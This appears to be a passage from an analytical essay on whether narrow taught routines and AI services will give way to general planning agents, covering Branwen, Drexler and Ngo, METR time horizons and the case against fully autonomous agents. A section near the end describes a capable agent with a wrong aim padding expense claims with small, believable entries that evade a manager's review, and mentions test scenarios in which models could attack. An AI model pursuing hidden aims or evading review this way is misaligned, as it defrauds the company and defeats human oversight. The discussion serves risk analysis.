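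The Act also has a rule much like the FDA's change control plans. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider set out in the original assessment don't count as substantial. The Act uses "adaptiveness" to mean this ability to change through learning during use. A planning agent whose model stays the same might therefore not be adaptive in the legal sense, even if it takes a different route to its goal on every run.

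## Will users stay with narrow routines as general agents improve?

Suppose an employee starts with a taught routine for expense reports. In April, the routine stops because a taxi receipt is missing, so the employee lets a planning agent search their email for it. In May, the expense site adds a category, and the employee lets the agent choose categories too. By autumn, the employee tells the agent "do my expenses". Nobody decided to replace the routine, but each handover saved a few minutes immediately and added risk that was hard to see.

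In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that narrow AI in general doesn't last. A "tool AI" only supplies information for a person to act on, such as a route suggested by a map program, while an "agent AI" takes the actions itself. Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools economically and be more intelligent.

The economic part rests on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate the total time. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system needs for each decision, even an instant algorithm can only double its speed. The person's role can also shrink, as it did in chess games between teams that each paired humans with programs. The humans at first chose most of the moves and later picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the human on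 the other side made a mistake.

This argument needs some adjustment for taught routines, which already act without a person. GPA was about ten times faster than the planning agent in its trial, so speed alone is no reason to drop a routine. The delays come from the work the routine leaves to a person. Suppose a report takes 60 minutes by hand, and a routine does everything except the 10 minutes of work on missing receipts and unexpected stops. Even an infinitely fast routine makes the whole job only six times faster. Cutting those 10 minutes to two would make it 30 times faster. Users therefore have an incentive to hand over the exceptions, which are the cases that nobody demonstrated.

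Branwen argues that a system learns better if it can choose its own actions. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then reached superhuman strength by playing against itself and exploring positions that had never come up in human games. Branwen also offers a proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose not to act. Similarly, a planning agent with a library can always run the taught routine. But it has to recognise when to do so, and in a crowded library, the agents that Liu, Chen and Zhang tested opened only about a quarter of the skills they needed. The proof also doesn't cover safety, because an agent that can do everything a routine does can also do harmful things that the routine can't.

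Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, and expects people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". Much then depends on who judges whether agents are worse. An employee has to deal with every stop, while the company bears most of the losses from silent errors. If an agent stops less often than a routine but makes more silent errors, an employee who counts only the stops will prefer the agent, however large those losses are.

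People can therefore come to rely on planning agents before the agents are reliable enough to make routines unnecessary. The incentive argument is good evidence for this early reliance, but it provides little evidence about whether the agents will become that reliable.

### Can narrow services do a general agent's work?

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that general usefulness doesn't require a general agent. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, many systems each perform a bounded task, and some develop new services as people need them. To cure a disease, for example, separate systems could model the biology, design experiments, manage projects and criticise research proposals, while people oversee the funding and the clinical trials. A single agent would need the same abilities, so combining them wouldn't simplify the problem, and the parts would be harder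 to test separately or use as checks on each other.

Drexler expects competition to push people to hand over some decisions but not others. In missile defence and financial trading, a slow response can be fatal or expensive, so machines will take control. Long-term strategy is less urgent, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. By this reasoning, a company could automate expense filing and still have people decide what counts as an expense.

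Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (2019) replies that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks are also hard to divide: to write the reply, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it constantly, and it's unclear how separate services would share that work. Services that need similar abilities would also be more efficient as one system.

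Ngo also doubts that people would keep making the final decisions. A company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice. A service that coordinates all the others would need broad knowledge and have to make long plans, which could make it a dangerous agent itself. The same problem arises in a library of routines when a model chooses the sequence.

Drexler concedes some of this. He finds "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that services could interact in unintended, agent-like ways. He also expects people to build general agents eventually unless someone actively prevents it. The disagreement is mostly about whether general agents would be useful enough to displace the services.

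So far, the products fit neither prediction exactly. OpenAI and Anthropic save recordings as narrow skills, but the same general model reads all of them. Replay is still much cheaper, since EchoPath used about 97% fewer tokens than an agent that planned afresh. Routines may therefore survive because agents write and run them to save money, even if people stop teaching or choosing them, but that would preserve little human control.

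### What people have preferred so far

In the University of Waikato thesis *Automating iterative tasks with programming by demonstration*, Paynter (2000) tested whether ordinary users could teach Familiar, the Macintosh system that predicted repeated actions. Users could teach it, but they tended to prefer other tools and chose Familiar only when those were unsuitable or unavailable.

This fits the idea that people care more about getting a job done than about teaching a machine to do it. But it's weak evidence about today's choice, because users in 2000 couldn't choose an AI agent that would do the whole job from a typed request. A short evaluation also can't show what people would do after months of practice.

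The recording features are too new to settle the question. Both came out in the summer of 2026, so a monthly routine recorded at launch would have run only about five times by early December. A useful study would follow routines for a year and record whether people who dropped them went back to manual work or switched to a planning agent. Counting saved skills wouldn't be enough, because an agent may stop following a skill long before anyone deletes it.

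Other evidence is mixed. In February 2026, Feng and Chen judged, without counting them, that most screen-operating agents in practical use were still at Levels 1 to 3 of their six-level scale, and so went no further than approved flows. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of a book warning about superhuman AI, argues that companies are building more independent agents because users want them. Cypher's seven testers in 1991 were all uneasy about giving up control. That unease seems to fade with use, since experienced Claude Code users approve everything automatically more often than new users do.

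### How soon could agents be reliable enough?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks with checkable answers.

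The growth rate seems solid, but the time horizons are less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 tasks, going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

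Progress is also slower where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

A success rate of 50% is far too low for expense reports. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* points out that horizons at 80% success are shorter but still grow exponentially. Even 80% is too low, so applying the trend to office work requires an assumption about much higher success rates. The simplest is that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of work. If H is the 50% horizon, the probability of completing a task of length t is then

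P(success) = 2^(−t/H)

For a ten-minute report and a 27-hour horizon, this gives a success rate of 99.6%, or about one failure in 230 reports. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the failure rate will fall below 0.1% in about eight months.

Data from inside AI companies are much less encouraging. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's figures for real work with extrapolations of METR's chart. For the best models on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon at 80% success was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. OpenAI's estimate was therefore about 12 minutes. If we again assume a constant failure rate, an agent with a 12-minute horizon would fail at about one in six ten-minute reports.

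Neither estimate, one failure in 230 or one in six, fits expense reports well. METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, while the companies' figures cover messy research work, some of which may have been impossible for anyone. Artificial Analysis measured a 98% success rate on simple office tasks, or one failure in 50, which falls between the two estimates. The gap between them mainly shows that a time horizon is a poor guide to how an agent will do on a short, familiar job. A time horizon also doesn't separate errors that go unnoticed from cases where the agent visibly stops.

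Planning agents could plausibly match good routines on short, checkable office jobs within a few years. The evidence is much weaker for work that depends on judgement. Users are already starting to rely on agents, though. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had let it run some commands without asking.

### Why ability doesn't correct a wrong aim

Even a perfectly competent agent can be dangerous if it pursues the wrong aim. Suppose an agent has come to aim for the largest reimbursement. A clumsy agent might claim a £900 taxi ride, which the manager would reject, exposing the problem. A more capable one would avoid that mistake and make many small, believable claims that the manager would approve.

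A simple model shows when this matters. Let q be the probability that an agent has a wrong aim, and c the probability that it achieves whatever it attempts. A blunder by an agent with the right aim costs B, and success by an agent with a wrong aim costs W. Ignoring the cost of failed attempts at a wrong aim, the expected harm per run is

E = (1 − q)(1 − c)B + qcW

Raising c reduces the first term and increases the second. Suppose q is 0.1%, B is $100 and W is $1 million. As c rises from 90% to 99%, the expected cost of blunders falls from about $10 to $1, but the expected cost of wrong aims rises from $900 to $990. At these values of q and B, raising c reduces the total only if W is below $99,900. An expense agent could rarely do that much damage, but an agent with access to a company's bank account or customer database could.

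Greater ability may also reduce q, though not automatically, because a better model misreads fewer requests. Two models never attacked in the UK AISI scenarios, but only Claude Opus 5.5 held back mostly because it judged the attacks wrong. That kind of improvement lowers q. A taught routine can also have a wrong aim if it learned the wrong rule, but it can act on that aim only through the steps it already has.

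### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that developers should stop short of the most independent kind of agent. The researchers, all at the AI company Hugging Face, set out five levels according to how much of a program's behaviour the model controls:

| Level | What the model decides | Expense example |
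|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the order of steps | Reads the amount on a receipt |
| Router | Which prepared path to take | Chooses the domestic or foreign form |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what values | Chooses the upload tool and a file |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Keeps working until it has filed the report |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes a program to collect receipts from a taxi site |

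Researchers examined how giving an AI system more control affects 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. Some benefits grow with autonomy, such as help that needs less guidance, but so do the risks to safety, security and privacy. The researchers found no clear benefit that only full autonomy provides, and they prefer systems in which people keep some control. Their analysis draws on research, product descriptions and news reports. It doesn't measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm.

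Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence, which some say would have to be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. This doesn't answer Branwen's point about incentives, since a company that keeps people involved may lose business to one that doesn't.

Their dividing line is also hard to apply. They define full autonomy in the text as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels mentions only creating and running new code. A coding agent in a sealed test environment would therefore count as fully autonomous by the table but not by the text. Definitions vary so much that in September 2026 *Defining AI Agents* still described fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation. A multi-step agent could also cause harm without new code, for example by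 emptying an account with an ordinary payment tool.

The paper describes, as a warning, a 1980 false alarm in which computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. Those computers weren't planning agents, so the case is better evidence for human checks before irreversible actions than for a ban on one kind of agent.

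A company can also limit what an agent is allowed to do without waiting for a ban. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a company can install a better model without giving it more freedom. If the employee had given the agent permission to search email only for April's report, the agent would have had to ask again in May.
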